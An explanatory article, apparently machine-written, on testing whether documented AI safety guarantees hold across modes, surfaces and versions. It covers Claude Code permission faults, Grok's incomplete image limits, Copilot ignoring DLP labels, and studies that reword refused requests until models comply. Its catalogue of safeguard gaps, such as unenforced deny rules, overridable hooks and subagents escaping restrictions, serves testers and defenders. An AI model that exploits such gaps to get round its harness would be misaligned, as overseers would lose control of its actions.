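# Checking that documented AI safety guarantees hold across every product mode

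## What a documented safety guarantee is and what can vary beneath it

A documented safety guarantee is a statement in published documentation that an AI product will, or will not, do something that matters for safety. For example, a company may promise on a help page to alert parents when a teenager's conversations point to self-harm. Another may promise in a coding assistant's manual that the assistant will never run a command the user has forbidden. Customers who cannot inspect the product have to rely largely on these statements.

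Most such sentences refer to "the product" in the singular, but the product comes in many forms. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the models behind ChatGPT and Claude on websites, in phone and desktop apps, in code editors and through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. Each of these is called a surface. On many surfaces the user can also choose a mode, a named way of running the product that changes its behaviour. In a plan mode, for example, a coding assistant proposes changes without making them. Models and software also change from version to version. A configuration is one complete choice of mode, surface, model, version, settings and hosting provider, and a guarantee that holds in one configuration may fail in another.

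### Where guarantees appear

Guarantees appear mainly in four kinds of document. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran before release. A model specification sets out how the developer wants its models to behave. Help pages explain a product to customers, and developer documentation explains to programmers how to configure it or build on it.

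These documents commit their publishers to different degrees. A system card consists largely of measurements, which a reader can easily mistake for promises. A specification is a statement of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It explains that the models in service fall short because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation, and because models carry its lessons into new situations in unintended ways. A ChatGPT answer that departs from the specification is therefore a defect, but of a kind OpenAI has told readers to expect.

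The same specification also contains real commitments, but their scope depends on where the model is used. OpenAI commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encourages API developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. People who use the model through another company's app are therefore covered only by a recommendation.

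### Enforced rules, model-dependent behaviour and promises of a service

How to check a guarantee depends mainly on what makes it true. Some guarantees describe an enforced rule, a restriction that ordinary software applies whatever the model decides. The permission rules that users write for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work this way. Before an action runs, the software looks for a matching "deny" rule, then an "ask" rule, then an "allow" rule, and applies the first match, so a narrow "allow" rule can't override a broad "deny" rule. Anthropic writes that these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Instructions in a prompt, or in a project's file of standing instructions, only shape what Claude tries to do.

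An enforced rule gives the same result each time it meets the same action under the same settings, so it is the easiest kind of guarantee to check. But it covers only what its code checks. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so they can guarantee that the agent cannot issue commands of a certain form, but not that it cannot run a particular program. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program that the command starts, and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written. A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses that a running program can reach.

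Model-dependent behaviour relies on a trained model's outputs, so it holds only at some rate, which more training may raise. The standard example is refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which the company sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no further instructions, 94.67% of the responses did not help with the harm.

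The division between the two kinds is not always where a user would expect. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user, and the software blocks whatever the classifier rejects. The blocking is an enforced rule, but the judgement that triggers it is model-dependent, so Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Other guarantees are promises to provide a service or follow a process, often with people in the loop. In OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company says it may notify parents of a serious safety concern if their account is linked to a teenager's. Trained reviewers assess concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before OpenAI sends any notice. Despite this general wording, notices about disordered eating apply only to the ordinary Chat mode, not to Work, where ChatGPT runs code and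 browses for the user, or to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Parents may also be told that ChatGPT has ended a conversation or suspended an account over a concern about violence, but only activity in Chat, not in Work, Codex or voice mode, can trigger those actions. OpenAI is still rolling out these violence-related notices, so some linked accounts do not have them yet. An outsider who sees no alert cannot easily tell whether the system missed the concern, a reviewer dismissed it or the feature had not reached that account.

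A broad promise can contain all three kinds. For example, "ChatGPT protects teenagers" covers the model's trained restraint on topics such as eating disorders, a "quiet hours" setting that blocks access on a schedule, and notices to parents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides the protections for users under 18 into behaviour trained into the model and safeguards in the system around it.

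### The layers of a product

A user's request passes through several layers before it has any effect, and a guarantee can rest on any of them. The bottom layer is the model, the trained network. A new model version replaces that network and, at the same time, every behaviour that depends on it. Products can differ even when they use the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, and differ only in the safeguards around them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the pair released that November, with Fable open to everyone and Mythos reserved for organisations that apply for access.

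The next layer is the system prompt, which is text that the company or a developer places before the conversation. It varies by surface. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps begin every conversation with one, and Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API. For current models, the company publishes a single version, which some chats use when web search is off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions, so a user who turns on search may be replacing this layer with text that outsiders cannot read.

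The effect can be large. With a near-final version of the consumer system prompt, Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so failures fell from about one in 19 to about one in 213. In longer conversations testing child safety, Anthropic found appropriate behaviour in 84% (±6 points) on the API and 100% on the consumer site. A reader who uses one surface would get the wrong impression from the other's figure alone.

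Input and output classifiers, usually separate models, screen what goes into the main model and what comes out. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises app developers using its API to add moderation, human review and input limits, but each developer decides whether to include them. AI companies often switch this layer off in testing to see how the model behaves on its own. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations of GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, and notes that its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, measure only one of several layers. Anthropic's two percentages also leave out the additional safeguards it applies in production. Such scores are informative about the model, but they describe a configuration that ordinary users do not get.

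The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, applies permissions and runs its actions. Most of the effects of changing modes occur in the harness. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the option to bypass permissions is available. Deny rules hold in every mode, even bypassPermissions, which skips nearly all prompts. Programmers can build on the same harness through Anthropic's Agent SDK, where they can mark a custom tool as "always ask". The effect of this setting depends on the mode. In dontAsk mode, which never prompts, the harness denies every call to that tool. In auto, plan or bypassPermissions mode, according to Anthropic, the harness can approve the call before the developer's own approval code runs.

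Account settings include the choices made by a user, parent or administrator, and the defaults for everything they did not change. OpenAI warns parents that a changed control may apply only to new conversations, so two open chats on the same account can have different settings.

The last layer is the hosting provider, the company whose servers run the model. Businesses can use Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and auto mode supports fewer models on those three clouds. Where a platform lacks Anthropic's server-side review of actions, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests instead.

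These layers combine to determine whether a new Claude Code session prompts the user before most edits and commands. It does in Manual mode, but in auto mode the classifier decides instead. The table gives the starting mode that Anthropic documents for sessions where no flag or settings file sets one.

| Session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Terminal or VS Code editor, version 2.1.283 or later | Auto |
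| The same on macOS or Linux, versions 2.1.228 to 2.1.282, on a Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan | Auto |
| The same versions on other plans | Manual |
| Terminal or VS Code in an organisation with the configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | Manual |
| Terminal on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, with a model that auto mode does not support there | Manual |
| Non-interactive or Agent SDK run, version 2.1.302 or later | Manual |
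| Non-interactive or Agent SDK run before 2.1.302 that does not fetch Anthropic's feature flags | Possibly auto |

### The problem in symbols

Let C be the set of configurations that a guarantee covers, and X the set of possible inputs. An input here means everything that reaches the product from outside, including earlier messages, files and web pages. Let P(x, c) stand for "the promised property holds when the product receives input x in configuration c". The guarantee is then

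∀c ∈ C, ∀x ∈ X: P(x, c)

or in words, P holds for every input in every covered configuration. A test observes a few pairs (x₁, c₁), …, (xₙ, cₙ). One failure among them refutes the guarantee. Any number of passes leaves the remaining pairs open, unless there is some reason to think that they behave alike.

For an enforced rule, the same few lines of code often make the decision in several configurations, so examining those lines tells you something about all of them. Behaviour that depends on the model can't be checked this way, because the same input can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. P(x, c) then becomes a probability p(x, c), and developers publish its average, r(c), over a collection of test inputs. Anthropic's 94.67% and 99.53% are values of r for two configurations on the same collection. An average of 99% can still include an input that fails every time. The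 average also depends on who chose the inputs. OpenAI built its Astra evaluations from cases that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

A hypothetical assistant shows how a guarantee of this form can fail. Its help page includes the sentence "The assistant asks before deleting files." The assistant is available as a desktop app and a code editor extension, and both have a standard mode and an unattended mode for overnight jobs.

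On the desktop app in standard mode, the harness detects the delete command and holds it until the user answers a question. A tester requests deletions in two hundred different wordings, and the question appears each time. Then a customer asks the assistant to tidy a project, and it runs the project's own clean-up script, which removes forty files. The harness shows no question because it checks only for the delete command. P is therefore false at a pair (x, c) that the guarantee covers on any reading, and the tester missed it because all two hundred test inputs were other members of X.

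Unattended mode deletes without asking, because nobody is at the keyboard to answer. A customer who loses a folder overnight calls this a broken promise. The company replies that the sentence was about standard mode. They agree on what happened and disagree about C, which the help page never stated, and no further test can settle that. The company has to write the scope down. (Whether emptying a file counts as deleting it is a separate gap, in P, and falls to the oracle, the rule that decides whether a result passes.)

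Suppose the company fixes the first fault and changes the sentence to read "in standard mode, in the app and the editor". Testers check version 4.1 of the desktop app and find no failures. But most customers use the editor extension, and version 4.2 of that extension has dropped the question by accident. The test results are accurate, but they don't cover the configuration most customers use, and for those customers the guarantee is false.

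Usage figures suggest that the gap between tested and actual configurations is wide in real products too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for letting shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. These users can learn little from a test on a fresh installation about how often their own copy will stop and ask. Developers can also be mistaken about what they tested. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

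## Cases in which a configuration broke a stated guarantee

Many real counterparts to the hypothetical assistant's faults appear in Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (Anthropic, 2026). An entry for a permission fault usually identifies the configuration that failed and the version that fixed it, but seldom records who noticed the fault or which version introduced it.

Published fixes are a poor sample of all faults. A fault appears in a changelog only if someone notices it and the company fixes it and chooses to describe the fix. Several Claude Code releases between August and October 2026 have no description beyond "Bug fixes and reliability improvements". A company that published no changelog would appear to have no faults, so Anthropic's long list is not evidence that Claude Code is less reliable than its rivals. Readers also cannot tell from the list how common each cause is.

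A rule that is too strict is also much easier to notice than one that fails to block something, because the first stops work and people complain, while the second leaves the user with a session that seems to be running normally. Changelogs probably also cover enforced rules better than model-dependent behaviour, because a code fix belongs to a numbered version, while a change in how often a model refuses a request may get no entry.

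### Protections missing from one surface

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X and as a separate website and app. In early January 2026, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January, after widespread condemnation, the Grok account on X posted that "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. That sentence did not include which of these products the limit applied to.

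Reporters found exceptions to the limit the same day. According to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), people could still generate images in the separate app without subscribing. TechSpot later explained that on X itself, the limit stopped only free users who made their request in a public reply to the Grok account. They could still reach the image editor in other ways on X's website and in its app.

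X's safety team announced stricter measures in the middle of the month. DW quotes its statement that X had acted to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. X would also block all users from generating such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in places where they are illegal. The wording covered only Grok on X, not the separate website, Grok.com. Matthews (2026) noted the omission in the *Washington Times* on 15 January and quoted Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, who had told *Wired* that Grok.com still produced images of a kind that Grok on X would not.

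The 9 January post was false on its plain reading. X's later statement didn't mention Grok.com, so it wasn't false about that site, but anyone who had heard only that X had blocked such images would probably have expected the block to apply there too. Staff at *The Verge* could also still edit images on 15 January. Matthews doesn't say where they used Grok, and the later statement is contradicted only if they used it on X.

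The limits therefore did not cover the separate service on either date, six days apart, and Matthews reports no fix. xAI appears to have placed the limits on particular routes to the image generator rather than in the generator itself, where they would have applied to every route.

A milder case of the same kind occurred in Claude in Chrome, a feature that lets Claude operate a web browser. Until 28 August 2026, in sessions where the user had turned off telemetry (the reporting of usage data to Anthropic), browser actions went through the Chrome extension's own prompts instead of Claude Code's permission checks. They now go through Claude Code's checks whether telemetry is on or off. Anthropic's changelog lists this as a change rather than a fix.

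### Restrictions that did not reach a subagent or a session

A coding agent often hands part of a task to a subagent, another instance of a model with its own instructions and tools. The harness has to apply the session's restrictions separately to each subagent.

Claude Code's `availableModels` setting restricts which models people can use. Until Anthropic released *v2.1.172* on 10 June 2026, the restriction did not apply to a model chosen specifically for a subagent, to the separate "advisor" model or to the menu for dispatching agents. An organisation that had tested one model and excluded the rest could therefore have had an untested model doing part of its work. The release notes do not give a start date for the gap. The same release let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, so the restriction had to apply in more places.

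Anthropic's *v2.1.178*, released five days later, fixed two related faults in Claude Code. Developers can list forbidden tools in a subagent's definition, but Claude Code had silently ignored any entry that banned all of an MCP server's tools at once. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools to a model.) In auto mode, a classifier is supposed to review actions "before they run", according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, but it had not been reviewing the launch of subagents, so a subagent could request a blocked action without review.

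Restrictions have also failed to reach the main session. An organisation can send settings to its staff's copies of Claude Code, and Anthropic states that these managed settings "cannot be overridden by user or project settings". But if a copy had a fresh configuration directory, the organisation's permission rules could arrive while the program was still starting, and then they had no effect for the entire session. The fault could have affected a new employee's first session, and could have repeatedly affected a build server that starts from a clean image each time.

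Anthropic fixed this fault in *v2.1.163* on 4 June 2026, again without saying when it began. The same release added a managed setting that stops Claude Code from starting if its version is too old. Versions before 2.1.163 lack this check, so the setting can't block the copies that had the fault.

A rule that an administrator changed during a session could also fail to apply to that session. Administrators can switch off auto mode for everyone, but before version 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode stayed in it until the session ended. An organisation that switched off auto mode after an incident would have had to end those sessions as well. Since that version, a running session leaves auto mode when it receives the new setting.

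Settings can also reach the wrong process. To save time, Claude Code can run a background agent in a process it has already started. Before version 2.1.172, an agent run this way could read another directory's project settings, including the user's decisions about whether to trust that directory and its tools. A user who had approved one project's tools might in effect have approved them for another.

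### State lost or carried over between sessions

Anthropic normally guarantees that in plan mode "edits stay blocked until you approve the plan". But if a user closed a conversation before approving the plan and returned to it later with no permission mode set, it resumed outside plan mode in the VS Code extension and in non-interactive runs where a separate tool answered permission requests. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates*, lists the fix among the 61 changes in the release of 25 August. The entry omits the version in which the problem began and how it was discovered.

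The harm depended on which mode the session resumed in, presumably the default for new sessions. In Manual mode, Claude Code would still have asked before editing a file. But by the time of the fix, auto mode had become the default for some subscribers' new VS Code sessions. For them, the classifier's judgement would have replaced the user's approval. If so, an unrelated change of default made the fault in plan mode worse.

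There are several ways to return to a conversation, and Anthropic now documents what each one does when the conversation ended in plan mode.

| Way of returning | Does plan mode return? |
|---|---|
| Terminal, reopening the last conversation or a named one | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Terminal, choosing from a list at launch | Yes, unless the command sets a mode or asks for a copy of the conversation |
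| `/resume` command inside a running session | Yes, unless the conversation was already open earlier in the same run |
| VS Code extension | Only from version 2.1.246 |
| Non-interactive run | Only from version 2.1.246, and under further conditions |

Another exception arises when a user's deny rule blocks the tool Claude uses to present a plan. Claude could then never ask for approval, so Claude Code does not restore plan mode. By design, a rule that restricts the agent therefore removes a different restriction. A tester who had read only that edits stay blocked would have no reason to test plan mode with this deny rule.

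The interface can show a different mode from the one a session is running in. Remote Control lets people follow a session running on their own computer from a browser or phone. Before version 2.1.202, some of these sessions did not report their mode, so Claude's website and mobile app could show the wrong one. Anthropic says that the error affected only the label and that approval prompts followed the actual mode. Even now, a session never reports bypassPermissions to the website, so the label doesn't change when someone at the computer switches to that mode. The label is therefore an unreliable way to confirm which mode a test has covered.

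Consent has also carried over between modes. Claude Code used a security dialog to ask users to approve certain managed settings, such as ones that run shell commands. According to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes, non-interactive runs, which have nobody to ask, permanently recorded the user's consent without showing the dialog. Anthropic fixed this on 11 July 2026. On 31 October, it dropped the approval step for settings that its own servers send to Team and Enterprise accounts. A test that still required the dialog for those settings would be checking a guarantee that Anthropic has withdrawn.

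### Rules that the software accepted but did not apply

One kind of deny rule failed in every mode, despite the promise that deny rules "block in every mode". Claude's WebFetch tool retrieves web pages, and the rule `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` should cover every subdomain of the site. Before version 2.1.172, according to Anthropic, such rules "never" matched a subdomain, whether the user had written them to deny, ask or allow. That wording suggests that this form of rule had not worked in any earlier version.

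A user could have noticed the fault in an allow rule, because Claude Code would have kept asking for permission, but a deny rule that fails gives no such sign. The same release fixed a more visible fault, in which Claude Code rejected at startup any file rule with a wildcard in the middle of its pattern. Users therefore had a chance to learn that those rules were not in force.

If an organisation's managed settings contained one invalid entry, Claude Code silently stopped enforcing all the valid ones. Anthropic fixed this in *v2.1.166* on 6 June 2026. The bug did not literally break the promise that users could not override managed settings, but the organisation still lost the protection those settings provided.

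Anthropic has since made more of these mistakes visible. Version 2.1.166 added a startup warning for deny rules that name an unknown tool. This mistake is easy to make because a tool's name on screen may differ from its name in rules. For example, "Stop Task" on screen is `TaskStop` in a rule. Since 3 September, Claude Code has reported rules with stray text after the closing bracket as invalid. Previously, it accepted such rules, but they never matched anything.

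An allow rule can also match more than its author intended. Version 2.1.246 introduced a warning for one such pattern, a wildcard before the part of a shell command that determines what the program does. Ishikawa, who works at Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products, tested the warning. Claude Code printed it for a rule with the wildcard in that position but not for a rule in the recommended form. The program finished with exit code 0, which signals success, in both cases, so a script that checked only the exit code would not have detected the warning. Since 26 October, Claude Code has shown each user a warning about a rule in a settings file only once unless the rule changes.

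In early 2026, a Microsoft safeguard for confidential emails worked in some folders but not in others. Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which limits what software may do with labelled material. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft's description of Copilot, its AI assistant, as "designed to exclude protected content from Copilot access". According to Microsoft's advisory, quoted by Windows Central, the "work tab" of Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails even where the organisation had configured a DLP policy.

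Whether the policy kept Copilot from using labelled messages depended on the folder they were in. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in Sent Items and Drafts. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, though a sent message may contain the emails it answers. An administrator who tested the policy with a labelled message in an inbox would have seen it work.

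Customers noticed the fault on 21 January 2026, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Office365ITPros, a site for administrators, later spotted an advisory about it on Microsoft's admin portal. The fix had not reached everyone when Neowin published its story. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reported Microsoft's confirmation on 19 February, about four weeks after customers noticed the fault. Microsoft eventually deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. These reports don't say when the fault began, so the four weeks don't measure how long it lasted.

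Copilot processed material that the organisations had set a rule to keep it from processing. According to DIGIT, Microsoft said in its defence that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see". That may well be right, since people can open their own sent messages and drafts, but the rule covered what Copilot could process. A test that checked only whether one employee could read another's mail would have missed the bug.

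### Interactions between settings

An interaction fault is a failure that appears only when two or more settings have particular values together. Claude Code had one in its hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in a session, for instance to inspect a command before it executes. An organisation can impose hooks on its staff through managed settings, and users can turn hooks off with their own setting, `disableAllHooks`. Before version 2.1.49, the user's setting also turned off the organisation's hooks, despite the promise that users cannot override managed settings. Each setting worked correctly when the other was absent. The entry in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.49* includes the number 26637, which looks like a GitHub issue number, so somebody may have reported the fault there.

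Another example involves `--setting-sources`, an option that limits which settings files Claude Code loads. Until version 2.1.246, the sandbox ignored this option when it worked out which files a command could reach. If an excluded file granted extra access, the sandbox was looser than the user intended, and if it imposed limits, the sandbox was tighter. Ishikawa advises people who use the option with the sandbox to check whether their restrictions were in effect.

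Several faults with other causes also occurred only under a combination of conditions. Plan mode was lost only when a user resumed a conversation that had ended in plan mode, did so on one of two surfaces, and did not explicitly choose a permission mode. The organisation's rules went missing only when the configuration directory was fresh and settings arrived at a particular moment during startup. Testing each setting on its own would not have found either fault.

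Repairs can create new interaction faults. A Claude Code user can write a deny rule that stops Claude from reading files in certain folders. In version 2.1.259, Anthropic extended such rules to the arguments of shell commands. But a rule that protected every folder named `build` then also blocked `npm run build`, a routine command for preparing software for use, because the command contains that word. The block applied in every mode. Anthropic withdrew the change on 3 September 2026, at most nine days after releasing it.

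In a later, narrower attempt, version 2.1.268 of Claude Code checked rules against reading or editing files on shell commands that its permission checker can't analyse. Ordinary commands failed this time too, because Claude Code denied some that it would previously have shown to the user for approval. Anthropic reversed the change on 15 September, and Claude Code again asks the user to approve those commands.

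## Turning documentation into testable claims

Faults like these are easier to find when the tester knows what the company promised. The sentence "edits stay blocked until you approve the plan" leaves open which tools count as editing, which surfaces the guarantee covers and what a tester should see when it works. A claim is one checkable assertion extracted from a guarantee, with its scope, conditions and expected result written out.

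The tester extracts a sentence from the documentation, splits it into single assertions, and writes out the subject, scope, conditions and exceptions of each. The tester then decides whether an outsider could observe the result, chooses an oracle (a way to judge whether the result is correct), and links the claim to test inputs.

### A setting that covers every mode but only three tools

On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code called `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`. According to the changelog, when the setting is on, "Write, Edit and NotebookEdit refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode".

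The sentence names three tools, so it splits into three assertions. Write creates or overwrites a file, Edit changes part of one, and NotebookEdit changes a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Each tool needs its own record because an update could break one and leave the others working.

"Every permission mode" covers six modes: Manual, acceptEdits, plan, auto, dontAsk and bypassPermissions. With three tools, that makes 18 combinations to check. Claude can still write outside the project by other means. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, the setting doesn't limit shell commands, tools from MCP servers or the programs that hooks run. If Claude creates a file in the user's home directory with a shell command, that doesn't break Anthropic's promise. Users who want to limit shell commands too need the sandbox.

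"Working directories" needs a definition too. Anthropic's guide to permissions defines them as the directory where the user started Claude Code, plus any added directories. But for this setting, a directory added only by the repository's own settings doesn't count, presumably so that a downloaded project can't expand where Claude may write.

The setting requires version 2.1.314 or later and takes effect if any settings file the session loads turns it on. Some of Claude Code's own files, such as its plan files, stay writable. Claude Code cannot edit its settings files, even inside the working directories, because an edit could lift the block. The guarantee covers every mode but may not cover cloud sessions, where Claude Code "might not apply the key" because the tools already run inside a container that limits what they can reach.

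Anthropic suggests a test whose result an outsider can observe. The user asks Claude to use the Write tool to create a file outside the working directories, then checks that Claude Code refuses and gives the setting as the reason.

The oracle has to take account of which tool Claude called and why Claude Code refused, as well as whether the file exists afterwards. If Claude created the file with a shell command instead of Write, a tester who checked only for the file would report a failure that the claim doesn't cover. In plan mode, which blocks edits anyway, the file would be missing even if the setting did nothing, and the same tester would report a pass.

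The claim record for Write looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Claude Code refuses a Write call whose path is outside the working directories |
| Source | Changelog, 30 October 2026, and settings reference |
| Type | Enforced rule |
| Scope | All six permission modes, version 2.1.314 or later; no firm promise for cloud sessions |
| Condition | At least one settings file that the session loads sets the key to `true` |
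| Exceptions | Some of Claude Code's own files, such as plan files |
| Outside the claim | Shell commands, MCP tools, programs that hooks run |
| Observable from outside | Yes, from the tool call, the refusal message and the disk |
| Pass | Claude calls Write, Claude Code refuses and names this setting, and the disk is unchanged |
| Fail | Write changes the disk, or Claude Code asks for approval instead of refusing |
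| Inconclusive | Claude never calls Write, or Claude Code refuses for another reason |
| Test inputs | In each mode, a new file and an existing file outside the working directories, plus the same pair inside them as a control |

A tester can't reuse this record for a similar setting without reading the documentation again. Claude Code also has `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, whose name differs by one word, but unlike the setting for writing, it affects the shell. When it is set, Claude Code asks the user about commands it can't trace, even in `bypassPermissions` mode. If the sandbox is on, the block also applies to most commands inside it.

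The source field needs a date because a company's pages can contradict each other. Anthropic's guide to permissions gives `true` as the default for a setting that lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Its settings reference gives `false`, with a note that the default was `true` before version 2.1.324. The guide probably describes the older behaviour, but a tester who read only one page wouldn't know about the contradiction.

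### How many safety claims in system cards are testable

System cards are harder to work with than changelog entries because they mix assertions about a model with descriptions of methods, plans and advice. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure, called LEST, to the cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

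A program selected sections on mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and bias, and split them into 178 candidate statements. Three researchers judged each one and kept 56 claims that described what the model does or how it was trained. They rejected future plans, example prompts, advice to users and descriptions of how an evaluation worked. The program had missed five of the 15 relevant sections, but the researchers found nothing in those five that they could have used in their later tests.

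Next they decided which claims could be tested by prompting the model. A claim was untestable if it described one component in isolation, such as a system prompt, or something outsiders could not observe. Any other claim was testable if it contained a measurable rate, or if someone could write a prompt whose answer would objectively confirm or contradict it. Counting rates as testable is generous, because outsiders without the developer's test prompts will measure a different average. Even so, only 29 of the 56 claims were testable (20 of 31 for Claude and 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5). Of the other 27 claims, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat, 6 concerned an isolated component, and no prompt could settle the remaining 3.

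The team then looked for test inputs in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, and selected 97 that fitted the three subjects. A request counted as a test of a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the model's answer would be evidence about that particular claim. The benchmark covered 17 of the 29 testable claims. A company that reports a good score on a self-harm benchmark may therefore not have tested all of its own statements about self-harm.

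LEST used a single oracle, which counted a failure when a model refused a request but complied with a reworded version of it. This only makes sense for claims that imply refusal. It cannot test the claim that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", for instance, because a model that complies confirms the claim. The researchers judged the oracle suitable for 11 claims, and the benchmark covered 9 of them.

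Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. The team's software then produced 1,836 variants by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing, adding or removing words, or changing which group of people a request was about. Three automated judges labelled the answers, and their majority vote flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the variant. The researchers checked all 312 and confirmed 19.

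In 159 of the flagged cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so the model had good reason to answer. In another 94, the model hadn't really complied. Another 40 were unclear or left the researchers without a majority view. The rewording software usually kept the harmful intent, as it did in 134 of 150 variants in a separate sample, but only 88 of the 312 flagged variants had kept it. Models tend to answer harmless questions, so variants that had accidentally become harmless were overrepresented among the apparent failures. Checking a sample of the tests is therefore not enough, and someone also has to check the apparent failures.

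The 19 confirmed failures contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. The table follows all 56 claims to their outcomes.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Not testable by prompting | 27 |
| Testable, but no benchmark prompt applied | 12 |
| A prompt applied, but refusal was the wrong oracle | 8 |
| Tested, with a confirmed counterexample | 6 |
| Tested, with no counterexample observed | 3 |

Six of the nine claims were contradicted, but most of those contradictions rest on very few answers. Four of the six are about Claude and mental health or self-harm, and the study's breakdown by subject contains only one confirmed failure there, which counted against all four. A fifth comes from a sentence reporting Claude's results on BBQ, a test of bias in question answering. Its last clause is that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues read this clause as a statement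 about the model in general, and treated an answer listing ethnic slurs as a contradiction. The answer was clearly bad, but if the clause was only about BBQ, the answer isn't a counterexample, and the count falls to five of eight. A tester who splits a sentence into separate claims has to apply any scope stated in one part to the others.

For the three remaining claims, the researchers report "no counterexample observed" rather than calling them verified. They tried a limited set of variants and examined only the answers that the automated judges had flagged, so the count excludes any failures the judges missed. Two of the three claims concern Claude and violent or otherwise harmful content. The researchers confirmed six failures by Claude on that subject, but none came from a prompt they had linked to either claim. Calling those two claims verified would be odd when the same model had failed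 on related requests.

The study also tested each model in only one configuration, with default settings and no system prompt, so it did not compare product modes. Its counterexamples don't show whether the same requests would succeed on Claude's website or in ChatGPT, where a system prompt and other safeguards apply. The lack of counterexamples to three of the claims is also weak evidence that those claims hold in either product.

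The three researchers agreed less on the later decisions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.91 for whether a statement was a claim, 0.86 for whether the claim was testable, 0.64 for whether a prompt applied to it, and 0.46 for whether refusal was the right oracle. They agreed least on the oracle, which determines what counts as a failure, so a claim record should name whoever chose it and give their reason so that others can challenge the choice.

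### Tracing claims back to requirements

LEST starts from what a company chose to publish, so it can't show which important properties have little or no evidence. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from 74 claims in OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 to the requirement each seemed intended to satisfy. Two annotators, working with a third expert, identified 22 implicit requirements.

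Of the 74 claims, 29 supported a single requirement about biological and chemical capabilities, while only one supported "GPT-5 shall be fair". The fairness requirement can't be tested as written, because a tester would first have to choose a measure of fairness and a threshold. Another requirement, to continue research into users' emotional dependency, describes what OpenAI intends to do rather than how GPT-5 behaves. Several others compared GPT-5 with previous models, for example by requiring fewer hallucinations. To check these, a tester has to run the old model on the same inputs, which outsiders can't do once OpenAI withdraws it.

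The annotators also had to decide what some terms meant. The card defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions to the user. The annotators concluded that a biased answer is not necessarily deceptive, so they did not link the card's bias evaluation to the requirement about deception. They wrote their own definitions of other terms, including "safeguard" and "violent attack".

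These requirements are therefore reconstructions, and OpenAI might not accept all of them. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a dangerous capability, so it seems very unlikely that the company wanted to maximise it. A tester who used this requirement without checking it could mark a safer model as a failure. The method is better suited to finding gaps that a company should explain than to deciding whether the company has kept its commitments.

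### Generating tests from policy text

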